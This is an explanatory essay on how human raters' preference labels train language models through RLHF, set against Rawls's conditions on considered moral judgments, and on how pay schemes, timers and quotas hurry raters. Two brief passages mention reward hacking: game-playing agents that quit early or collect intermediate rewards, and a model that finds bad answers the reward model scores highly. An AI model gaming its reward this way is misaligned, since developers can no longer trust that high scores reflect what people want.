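# Time pressure in preference annotation and Rawls's conditions on considered judgments

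## How raters' choices train a language model

Preference annotation is the paid work of comparing a language model's answers and recording which one is better. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that turn such models into chat assistants use the recorded choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many of the choices concern ordinary quality, such as whether an explanation is clear, but some concern right and wrong. Those choices raise an older question in moral philosophy about when a person's moral judgment deserves weight as evidence. John Rawls answered it in 1951 with a set of conditions, several of which (calm, care, no personal stake) could be disturbed by a timer or a pay scheme.

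A rater is a person paid to judge a language model's answers to prompts, the text that users type. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt the rater chose as better.

### Why developers ask people at all

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and writing that down as a rule is harder than it looks, even for games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. Nobody has a rule for what makes a good answer to a question about a bereavement.

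People can often recognise the better of two answers even if they could not have written either, which is the practical reason for asking raters to compare answers. The idea of learning from preferences predates chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011.

### The path of one label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early account of the whole process for a general-purpose assistant. It describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Training recipes in 2026 have more stages, but Lambert (2025) still organises the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* around the same basic steps.

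A raw language model only continues text, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Before raters compare its answers, developers teach the model to answer questions by training it on examples with proper answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this, with answers that their raters wrote.

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks for a summary, and the model produces two. Summary A reads, "Your rent goes up by £40 in March. You have until 1 February to object." Summary B gives the same facts in the landlord's legal phrasing. A rater reads both and picks A. The record of this choice holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Training requires no other information from the rater, such as a reason for the choice or how long it took.

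In the real project, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This produces comparisons quickly, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. About 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. To save money, most comparisons were given to a single rater. When two raters judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

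Developers then use these records to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In practice, it is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number instead of text. Developers fit the model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices probable, which requires a formula that connects scores to choices.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

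P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula above comes from a model in which each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula and lets the score r be any real number. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

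Suppose the plain summary scores 2 and the legalistic one scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick the plain summary about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3.

(The match with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters is a coincidence. Two raters who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree with one another only about 61% of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² is roughly 0.61. Agreement of 73% would take a score difference of about 1.65, if every pair had the same one.)

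Training adjusts the reward model's scores to lower the average penalty across labels. The penalty for each label is −ln of the probability that the model had given to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. Less probable labels have a larger effect on the scores. Here, a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, while a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 100 raters compared the two summaries and split 73 to 27 in favor of A, the effects would cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap would settle near 1, so the fitted gap in effect reflects how lopsided the vote was.

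Most comparisons have only one rater, so the reward model can learn how raters' preferences divide only by pooling similar pairs, such as plain summaries against stiff ones across many prompts. This works tolerably well. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on.

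Every label has the same weight in the standard penalty, so a choice made after reading both answers twice counts as much as one made after a glance at the opening lines. The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement as noise around real underlying strengths. Careless slips that differ from rater to rater fit that assumption. But if working conditions pushed many raters the same way, the formula could not be used to distinguish that effect from a real preference.

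### From scores to a changed model

Once the reward model is trained, the next stage needs no raters. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. One rater's preference for a plain summary of a landlord's letter can therefore slightly affect answers to prompts that no rater saw.

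Developers also penalise the model for drifting far from where it started, because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training pushes the model hard enough towards high scores, it will find bad answers that score well. Even so, the labels had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

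Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. A person or an automated system still has to pick the better answer in each pair.

### Moral and non-moral comparisons

Both summaries contain the same facts, and the rater only has to say which one a tenant would understand more easily, so the choice is hardly a moral judgment.

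In another invented example, a user writes, "My ex-wife has moved and won't tell me where. How do I find her new address?" Answer A lists public registers and people-search websites. Answer B declines to help locate her and explains that a lawyer or a court can pass on documents. The user may have an innocent reason, such as serving papers or seeing a child, but his ex-wife may also have moved to get away from him. Whichever answer the rater picks, the choice expresses a view about how to treat a request that could harm a third person, which is a question that closer attention to the prose can't settle.

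The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters cover both sorts of choice. They list writing in clear language under helpfulness, and avoiding physical, psychological and social harm under harmlessness. They also give advice on trading one aim against the other, and this advice changed with the purpose of the work. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training data collection, and truthfulness and harmlessness first during the final evaluations. A conscientious rater might well have picked answer A under the training instructions and answer B under the evaluation instructions without any change of moral opinion. A label on a moral matter can thus record what the rater thinks is right, how well the rater applies somebody else's rule, or a blend of the two. Lambert lists it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or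 their own values.

The InstructGPT figures give only a rough idea of how many comparisons are moral ones. About 1% of the prompts behind the reward model asked for a moral judgment, but that count leaves out requests like that of the man looking for his ex-wife, who asked for directions. About 7% of the prompts had sensitive content, which is a closer measure but still not a count of moral choices. Some comparisons are also hard to classify. If the plainer summary of the landlord's letter had left out the tenant's right to object, a rater who marked it down would be judging something between clarity and fairness.

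How far anyone should trust the pipeline depends on whether its assumptions hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They find these assumptions plausible for clear differences in quality, but doubt them for judgments about harmfulness, political neutrality or controversial advice, where a rater may have no settled view before being asked.

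### What human labels still do in 2026

Human raters now do a smaller share of this work than they did for InstructGPT. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters' opinions, because software can compare a final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, drives much of the recent progress in reasoning. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check correctness does not by itself determine what to reward, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

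For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good response. An AI judge scores the response on each criterion, and the scores add up to a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can also turn these scores into preference labels and use them in the older, preference-based training method. Or they can have a language model compare responses directly. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that better fits the principle. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

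According to Lambert, model-written text has largely replaced human writing for example answers. For preference labels, academic experiments find that AI raters perform about as well as people, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can't easily check whether they are right, because the companies publish little about it, and Lambert concedes that nobody has studied whether human labels give finer control over a finished product. Some results favour dividing the work, with people labelling a set of difficult items and AI raters labelling the rest.

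Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is true, it is a good reason to keep people involved, because pooling labels reduces noise but not bias. But "low bias" describes people working under some set of conditions, and it might not hold for hurried raters.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Ghafouri and colleagues name safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas in which preference labels remain central. People also write the principles and many of the rubrics that AI judges apply, and they supply reference judgments for the tests of whether a model has improved. This suggests that human labels are becoming less common for questions with checkable answers but are still used where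 the answer depends on what someone values. In 2026, the man asking for an address is a more typical case for a human rater than a pupil with an algebra problem.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences in their labels depended on the instructions the raters received, who gave those instructions, and the context, "as a paid job". If a developer treats such labels as evidence of what people think is right, under what conditions should the raters have made them?

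## Rawls's conditions on considered judgments

John Rawls was an American philosopher best known for *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), grew out of his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. In it he asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding, at least in some cases, whose interests should come first when people's interests conflict. He thought that the objectivity of ethics depended on the answer. If someone could produce a reliable method for telling good moral rules from bad ones, it would not matter that emotions may cause our moral judgments or that moral codes may differ around the world.

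### Principles that fit the verdicts

Rawls modeled his method on inductive logic, which studies how far evidence supports a conclusion. People judge this all the time without consulting rules, as when a mechanic hears a noise and suspects the bearings. Logicians look for rules that would yield such judgments, then try the rules on cases where people are unsure. Rawls proposed to do the same in ethics by collecting judgments that deserve some trust and looking for principles that would have yielded them.

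Rawls called a set of principles an explication of competent judges' decisions if any competent person who applied the principles intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. An explication doesn't have to describe what the judges were thinking or what they meant by "right". The only way to show that it fails is to find a considered judgment for which the principles give no verdict or the wrong one.

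A reward model partly resembles an explication, since developers fit it to reproduce raters' choices. But Rawls wanted a few principles, stated in language that an average competent person could understand, and a reward model outputs only a score. He also expected that, besides fitting considered judgments, the principles would win competent judges' acceptance after open discussion and help settle live disputes, such as the one over punishment. He thought a principle should sometimes override a considered judgment. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that the person could not have chosen to lack, and many withdraw the blame when someone points this out. Rawls therefore treats considered judgments as strong but fallible evidence.

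Rawls's method also pools judgments. He expected individual quirks to cancel out once an explication covered many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. A distortion that all the judges shared would not cancel out, which is one reason the circumstances in which they judge matter as well as their number.

### The competent judge

Rawls's requirements for a competent judge are fairly modest. The judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, and knowledge of the facts of the case. He must also be reasonable, which means that he follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, keeps an open mind and tries to allow for his own biases. He needs enough sympathy to imagine each of the competing interests as if it were his own. Rawls deliberately leaves the judge's opinions out of the definition. He wants to argue for a principle on the grounds that competent judges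 seem to apply it, and this would be circular if applying the principle were what made them competent. These requirements don't exclude an ordinary paid rater, but the rater would have to learn the facts and imagine the competing interests afresh for each new case, which takes work.

### The seven conditions

Even competent people make bad judgments in bad circumstances. Rawls therefore sets seven conditions to pick out the judgments most likely to be correct, which he calls considered judgments. The invented case of the man who wants his ex-wife's new address can illustrate the conditions.

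Rawls first requires that the judge be immune from all of the verdict's reasonably foreseeable consequences. For example, the judge will not be punished for deciding a case one way rather than another. The second condition is that, so far as possible, the judge must not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way. Rawls imposes both conditions because a judge with something at stake has to weigh one of his own interests along with everyone else's, and fear and partiality are well-known obstacles to working out what is just.

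The judge must have no stake in the verdict. A salaried magistrate is paid to judge but earns the same whoever wins. On this reading, a rater paid a fixed amount per label has no stake in choosing one answer over the other. That rater may still have a stake in finishing quickly, which threatens a different condition, careful inquiry.

The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, so Rawls excludes all judgments on hypothetical cases. He also prefers cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life, because people have met such problems before and have had a chance to reflect on them. He wants judgments that people made in an effort to settle something. The request for the address involves a real conflict between the user and the woman who moved away if a real user typed it, but not if a rater made it up to produce training data. Even with a real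 request, the label comes too late to settle anything between the two of them, so it is doubtful whether annotation can fully meet this condition.

The judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair opportunity for everyone concerned to state their side, because a judge without the relevant facts can reach a just decision only by chance. Given enough time, a rater can read the prompt and both answers properly, and look up whether a court really does pass on documents in such cases. But no amount of time will let the ex-wife give her side. The rater has only the man's account, and can at best imagine her interests with as much care as his, as the competent judge does. This also takes time, and is probably one of the easier steps to skip.

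The judge must also feel certain that the judgment is right. Rawls calls this feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence. A rater who glances at the request and thinks "obviously fine" has certitude without much evidence, while one who reads everything twice and reaches a well-supported view may still feel uneasy about it. Rawls includes this condition because it seems more useful to study judgments that people feel are correct than ones that seem wrong or confused even to the people who made them, though he does not claim that certitude makes a judgment right.

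Rawls requires a considered judgment to be stable, meaning there must be evidence that competent judges have given the same verdict on similar cases at other times and in other places. Cases are similar when their relevant facts and competing interests are similar. If competent judges decide such cases one way one day and another way the next, none of their verdicts is a considered judgment. The same is true if a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and the rest say that they don't know. Rawls's reason is that it seems unreasonable to trust a judgment that competent people dispute.

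Instability over time and disagreement between people can look the same in a single round of labels. Suppose 100 raters split 50 to 50 over the request for the address (again, invented numbers). Half of them might always help the man and the other half always refuse. Or every rater might be tossing a coin, in which case about half would change their answer when they saw the same item again. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to show the item to the same raters a second time.

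Where only one rater has labelled a comparison once, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons, there is no direct evidence that the judgment is stable. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, answers the charge that Rawls's method is relativist by pointing out that it includes only judgments on which competent judges agree. But this condition means that if competent people remain divided over a question, there are no considered judgments on it to collect, however long each of them has thought about it.

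The last condition is that the judgment be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles", which means that the judge must not reach it by consciously and systematically applying such principles. Rawls does not mean "impulsive" or "instinctive". An intuitive judgment in his sense can follow a thorough inquiry and a long series of reflections on what each decision would lead to. It can even involve a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep their promises. Using a time limit to force raters to go with their gut therefore does not help to meet this condition.

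Rawls includes this condition to avoid circularity. He wants to support principles by showing that they are implicit in the verdicts of competent judges. If a judge decides a case by working out which outcome produces the most happiness, the verdict's agreement with that principle is no evidence for it. Raters who work from written guidelines are often in the same position. When a rater rejects an answer because the guidelines put harmlessness above helpfulness, anyone who studies the labels to find out what people think is right will partly rediscover the guidelines. This is acceptable to a developer who only wants raters to apply the guidelines.

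### A verdict without reasons

According to Rawls, a considered judgment is typically a judgment that, given certain facts and conflicting interests, one interest is to have preference over the others. It includes no reasons for the decision and "simply states the felt preference."

A preference label has almost the same form, with a prompt, two answers and a choice. The main difference is that a rater ranks answers, while Rawls's judge ranks interests, such as the woman's safety above the man's wish to find her. A rater may choose answer B over answer A because B protected her or because it was more polite. So even a careful moral label needs some interpretation before anyone can tell which interest the rater preferred.

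The missing reasons also help explain why the conditions matter so much. A verdict without reasons looks the same whether the rater spent an hour on it or a second. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as how long the rater had the item open or what the same rater chose a month later.

### Where the demand for calm comes from

Calm is not among Rawls's seven conditions, though it is easy to misremember it as one. The nearest passage comes later in the article, where Rawls explains why principles deserve some trust if they explicate considered judgments. He says we would have little confidence in principles that happened to explicate the judgments of people "under strong emotional or physical duress", or of the mentally ill. This counts against judgments made in great distress, but it concerns extreme cases, and Rawls uses it to support a point about principles. He also mentions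 fear when he explains why he excludes judges with something at stake, but he seems to mean fear of the verdict's consequences. A judge who was badly shaken by something unrelated to the case could still meet all seven conditions.

In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls says that we can discard judgments made with hesitation or with little confidence. He also sets aside those we give "when we are upset or frightened", and those where a particular answer would benefit us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes the same words about hesitation from the 1971 edition and also gives being scared or upset as an example of unsuitable circumstances.

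A footnote to section 9 says that the section follows the general point of view of the 1951 article, which may be why people combine the two lists. A handout for a Harvard philosophy course, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), gives a single list that excludes judgments made in ignorance of the relevant facts and judgments that are unstable over time, both from 1951, and judgments that people make when upset or frightened, from 1971. It also excludes judgments by people who are "otherwise not able to concentrate", a phrase that is not in Rawls's own lists but describes a tired rater at the end of a shift better than anything in them. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) likewise counts the ability to keep a judgment constant over time among the conditions of the 1971 book, although section 9 does not mention it.

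The 1971 list is shorter and looser than the 1951 one. The judge must still have nothing to gain. But where the earlier list required certitude, the later one excludes only judgments made with hesitation or low confidence, so a rater who was fairly sure would pass in 1971 but perhaps not in 1951. Section 9 does not require an actual conflict of interests, a hearing for all concerned or agreement among competent judges, and it does not exclude the conscious use of principles. Judgments may now include reasons, and Rawls wants principles that would yield the judgments "with their supporting reasons", whereas in 1951 he had only bare preferences to explicate.

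Careful inquiry is not a separate condition in the later list either, but parts of the idea remain. Rawls presumes that the person judging has "the ability, the opportunity, and the desire to reach a correct decision", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes ability to include being reasonably well informed. Early in the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also gives the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as examples of convictions that we think we have examined with care. Opportunity is probably the most important of the three for timed annotation, because a rater may be able and willing to judge well but not have enough time.

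Rechnitzer and Schmidt describe the later conditions as a weak filter that removes obvious sources of error without guaranteeing that the remaining judgments are true. They would rather have no filter, since hesitant or partial judgments can also have value. They also quote a 2001 passage in which Rawls says that the positions of judges, umpires and referees include conditions that encourage impartiality and judiciousness, so their verdicts can approximate considered judgments, so far as the case allows.

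The passage suits annotation well, because somebody designed the rater's job too. It also gives a reason not to treat speed as disqualifying in itself. The time a judgment needs presumably depends on how much the judge has to find out. A football referee often has a second or two to decide on a foul, but has seen the incident, knows the rules thoroughly and has made hundreds of similar decisions. A rater may be reading about the ex-wife and her new address for the first time.

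### What the conditions would mean for a rater

Employers can set the pace of annotation in several ways. A task timer limits how long a rater may spend on an item, or how much of that time the employer will pay for. A throughput target requires a set number of labels per hour or day, or sets a maximum time per label. Under a piece rate, the rater earns a fixed sum per finished item, however long it takes. Employers also check raters with hidden test questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the work. These can give the rater a stake in the verdict, because a rater whose answer differs from the expected one may lose pay or work.

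The table below lists the 1951 conditions in order and adds calm, a condition from the later book. Its last column marks the conditions that speed or pay could plausibly disturb. Whether a case involves a real conflict depends mostly on the choice of prompts, and whether raters apply principles consciously depends mostly on the wording of the guidelines, so slowing the work down would have little effect on either.

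Most of the measures are better evidence that a rater failed a condition than that the rater met it. A rater who spends five seconds on two long answers did not read them, but one who spends five minutes may have read them carefully or may have been doing something else. The table also includes retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on a second occasion.

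| Condition | What would count as meeting it | What could be measured | Can speed or pay affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from the consequences of the verdict (1951) | Neither choice exposes the rater to a penalty that the other would avoid | How often raters lose pay or work over a particular choice | Yes, pay |
| No immediate personal gain (1951 and 1971) | The rater earns the same for either choice | Pay for each possible choice; differences in labels between pay schemes | Yes, pay |
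| A real conflict of interests, preferably familiar and not too difficult (1951) | The prompt comes from a real user, and the rater knows this kind of problem | Share of prompts from real users; raters' reports of familiarity and difficulty | Hardly |
| Careful inquiry and a hearing for all concerned (1951) | The rater reads everything, checks doubtful facts and considers the people who are absent | Time spent against length of text; questions afterwards about what the answers said | Yes, both |
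| Certitude (1951; weaker in 1971) | The rater feels sure of the choice | A confidence rating with each label; use of a "can't decide" option | Yes, speed |
| Stability across times and judges (1951) | The same rater, and other competent raters, choose alike on similar items | Retest consistency; agreement between raters | Yes, speed |
| No conscious application of ethical principles (1951) | The rater judges the case without working it out from a guideline | Labels with and without written guidelines; raters' accounts of how they chose | Hardly |
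| Calm (1971) | The rater is not upset or frightened | Self-reported stress; heart rate | Yes, both |

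## How pay, timers and quotas set the pace of labelling

The time a rater spends on a comparison depends partly on the rater and partly on the terms of the job. Piece rates, task timers and throughput targets can all penalize raters for slow, careful labelling, though in different ways. An hourly wage can do the same if the employer limits the paid time per item or gives further work only to fast raters.

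### The arithmetic of a piece rate

Suppose a rater earns $0.30 per label (an invented rate) and wants to make $15 an hour. That takes 50 labels an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each. In general,

seconds per label = 3,600 × pay per label ÷ desired hourly earnings

The $15 is realistic for the United States. It was the median hourly wage in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of data workers by the non-profit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company.

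In 72 seconds, the rater has to read the prompt and both answers, look anything up, and choose. That time shrinks if the rater has to wait, unpaid, for items to arrive. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent 22.7 hours a week on the platform and earned nothing for about 34% of that time. If the rater in the example lost the same share of each hour, they would have to finish a label about every 48 seconds in the remaining time to earn $15 an hour.

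The rater can go slower and earn less. At three minutes a label, the same rate comes to $6 an hour. For a rater working at the 72-second pace, an extra minute on one comparison costs 25 cents in lost earnings, nearly the price of a label.

The rater would get the same 30 cents for choosing the clearer summary of the landlord's letter as for judging the request for the ex-wife's address. The address request probably needs more thought, so it pays less per minute, and a rater who can skip items has a reason to skip it.

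Mercor, which recruits raters and other specialists for AI developers, describes both effects in *Incentive Structures*, a guide for its clients. People on piece rates rush through the instructions, do as little as they can without getting into trouble, and skip items that look hard, so the finished data contains too many easy ones. An employer could pay more for difficult items, but Mercor warns that such prices are hard to maintain because the instructions keep changing. Mercor has a commercial reason to dislike piece rates, since it takes a percentage of hourly pay, but the arithmetic above gives the same result independently.

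### Hourly pay and its limits

Mercor recommends hourly pay instead, and says that many of the leading AI labs it works with have adopted it. A rater on a plain hourly wage loses no pay by reading an answer twice. Employers worry that hourly raters will work too slowly, and Mercor suggests several remedies, including paying for no more than a set number of minutes per task. It acknowledges that this discourages raters from taking on complex tasks that would take longer than the limit.

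Workers describe two kinds of time limit. A rater at the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a video review with a five-minute allowance paid for only five minutes, even if it took ten. At $14 an hour, the wage other Telus raters reported, such a review would pay $7 per hour worked. A former worker at Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired when its timer ran out, and the worker got nothing for the time already spent.

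The table below compares the schemes for a hypothetical job in which the employer expects each item to take five minutes and aims to pay about $15 an hour.

| Scheme | Pay for an item that takes 2 minutes | Pay for an item that takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Hourly wage, no limit | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Hourly wage, at most 5 minutes paid | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| Hourly wage, item expires after 5 minutes | $0.50 | Nothing |
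| Hourly wage with a 5-minute target average | $0.50 and a better speed score | $2.50 and a worse speed score |

A capped hourly wage can be worse than a piece rate for a rater who gets a mixture of easy and hard items. A rater who does one of each in the table works for 12 minutes. The piece rate pays $2.50 for this, or $12.50 an hour, because the quick item makes up for some of the time lost on the slow one. The capped wage pays $1.75, or $8.75 an hour, because the rater loses money on slow items and quick ones don't make up for it.

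The expiring timer puts the most pressure on raters near the end of a task. A rater who overruns a cap loses pay only for the extra minutes. But a rater who is still undecided at minute 58 of a task that expires after an hour could lose almost an hour's pay, and can avoid that by submitting either answer.

### Targets, scores and scarce work

Many employers also set an average estimated time, or AET, for each kind of task. In principle, this gives raters more leeway than a timer on each item. If the target is five minutes, a rater who does nine items in four minutes each can spend 14 minutes on the tenth and still average five minutes.

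This requires the rater to know how the employer calculates the score, and few do. Only 14% of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. One contractor on Google projects said that workers under pressure from layoffs could not tell whether their performance was average or better, and that many responded by working as hard as they could. Raters who have to be faster than unknown colleagues have no obvious point at which to slow down, whereas raters on a piece rate can decide that $12 an hour is enough.

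The penalty for working too slowly is often the loss of work rather than a deduction from pay. Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard, says in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back an item whose time allowance was too short, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. So a rater who couldn't finish an item properly in the time allowed ran some risk of a lockout by taking longer or handing it back, and could avoid that risk by submitting a rushed answer.

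Competition for work adds a pressure that appears in no contract. Katya, a worker quoted under a pseudonym in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, worked for Mercor on a project with too few tasks to go round. When a manager announced that new ones were coming, everyone dropped what they were doing and raced through them until none were left. Even with an hourly wage, a slow worker in this position loses the next task to somebody else. (If no next task is likely to come, the incentive reverses, and an hourly worker gains by making the current one last until the paid time runs out. So how hourly pay affects pace probably depends a good deal on the length of the queue.)

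### Google's raters in 2023

Stackhouse worked on Bard through Appen, a contractor. In May 2023 he warned Congress in a letter that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He submitted the letter to a Senate hearing on AI oversight, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). Appen dismissed him and five colleagues, citing business conditions, and reinstated them in June after they filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board.

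Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) quotes him as saying that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 minutes to verify, but in his September statement he spoke of two or three minutes for a task that needed ten. The 15 and ten minutes are one rater's estimates of how long the work should take.

The short deadlines have better support. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reports that documents shared with Bloomberg showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six people then working on contract for Google told her that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the past year. One trainer had recently compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, rating them for helpfulness and relevance. This is a preference label on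 a morally contested subject, but Alba does not say how much time was allowed for it.

In instructions quoted by Alba, Google told raters they did not need to perform "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. The dispute was therefore partly about what the task required. Three minutes might be enough time to form a rough impression of an answer about blood-pressure medicine but far too little to check the dose.

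Google disputed the claim that an automated system flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, determined working conditions. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions, and Accenture, another contractor on Bard, declined to discuss client work. It is still unclear whether software or a person did the flagging, but Google did not address in its reply whether the time targets were long enough.

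Google also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were only one of its ways of improving accuracy. If so, some of the hurried judgments were used to measure Bard rather than to train it, which affects how much weight these accounts can bear. Nobody told the raters where their feedback went, so they could not confirm this.

That September, lawmakers repeated the complaint in *Letter to Artificial Intelligence Companies on Data Worker Labor Conditions* (2023), from Senator Markey's office. They told AI companies that workers who were supposed to screen out dangerous answers might have little time to assess them. The letter shows that politicians took the claim seriously, but it adds no new measurement of pace.

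### GlobalLogic and the 2025 survey

By 2025, much of the testimony about Google's raters came from workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, and at the smaller staffing firms that supply it. A worker at one of these firms, Digitive, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task, and that the company monitored her times closely. Another Digitive worker said the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. If this account is right, some of the pressure came from contractors competing for Google's business, which would make it hard for any single contractor to relax the pace.

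These workers are paid by the hour, not by the task. GlobalLogic paid its directly employed "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and subcontracted workers $18 to $22 for the same job, according to a September 2025 WIRED investigation summarised in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that a rater told the Guardian she had felt pressure to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Her case and the five-minute tasks suggest that an hourly wage does not by itself give a rater time to be careful.

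Google's replies in 2025 were similar to those it gave in 2023. A spokesperson told WIRED that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions and Google audited its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic had not commented when Goreja wrote. Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helped it measure its systems but did not directly affect its algorithms or models.

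AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of these felt that the times were often too short to complete a task accurately. That is more than 55 people, if everyone answered the question. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week.

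These percentages describe the people who answered and can't be reliably extended to raters in general. The organisers tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, in jobs that included content writing and internet safety evaluation as well as judging model answers. The write-up is also careless in places, describing 31% as "nearly a quarter". The detail in the interviews is more useful, since people at different companies independently describe being allotted about five minutes and not being paid when they ran over.

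### Shrinking allowances in 2026

The newest accounts come from better-paid specialists and often describe time allowances that shrank during a project. A communications expert told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that soon after she joined a project for a leading AI lab, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of workers tripled at the same time, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

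In interviews with more than 30 workers for the 凤凰网 feature, nearly all of those who had worked for Mercor said that the demands grew while the time and pay shrank as projects went on. A retail specialist had to write requests for an inventory dashboard that were too hard for a chatbot to fulfil. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. After that, she began breaking the rules by using chatbots to help her write the requests.

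The specialists' tasks of several hours were a different kind of work from Bard's three-minute tasks. The specialists were writing difficult prompts, model answers and rubrics, and a single task could involve all three. We can therefore infer little from an eight-hour allowance about how long anyone gets to choose between two finished answers. The cases are alike in that the time for a given piece of work was cut, by more than half for the retail specialist.

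Not every project was like this. Katya said her first one at Mercor felt like a real job, with interesting work and good pay, until the company cancelled it without warning. The pace can evidently vary a great deal even within one company.

Some workers also hid how long they took. Chris, a former television writer, had to run software that recorded his working time to the second. He was afraid of losing his place on the project, so he switched the software off while he read the instructions, which made him look faster. He also switched it off when he exceeded the limit, and carried on unpaid. Companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. A Mercor spokeswoman gave a similar reason in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and said that some contractors had used AI to do the work.

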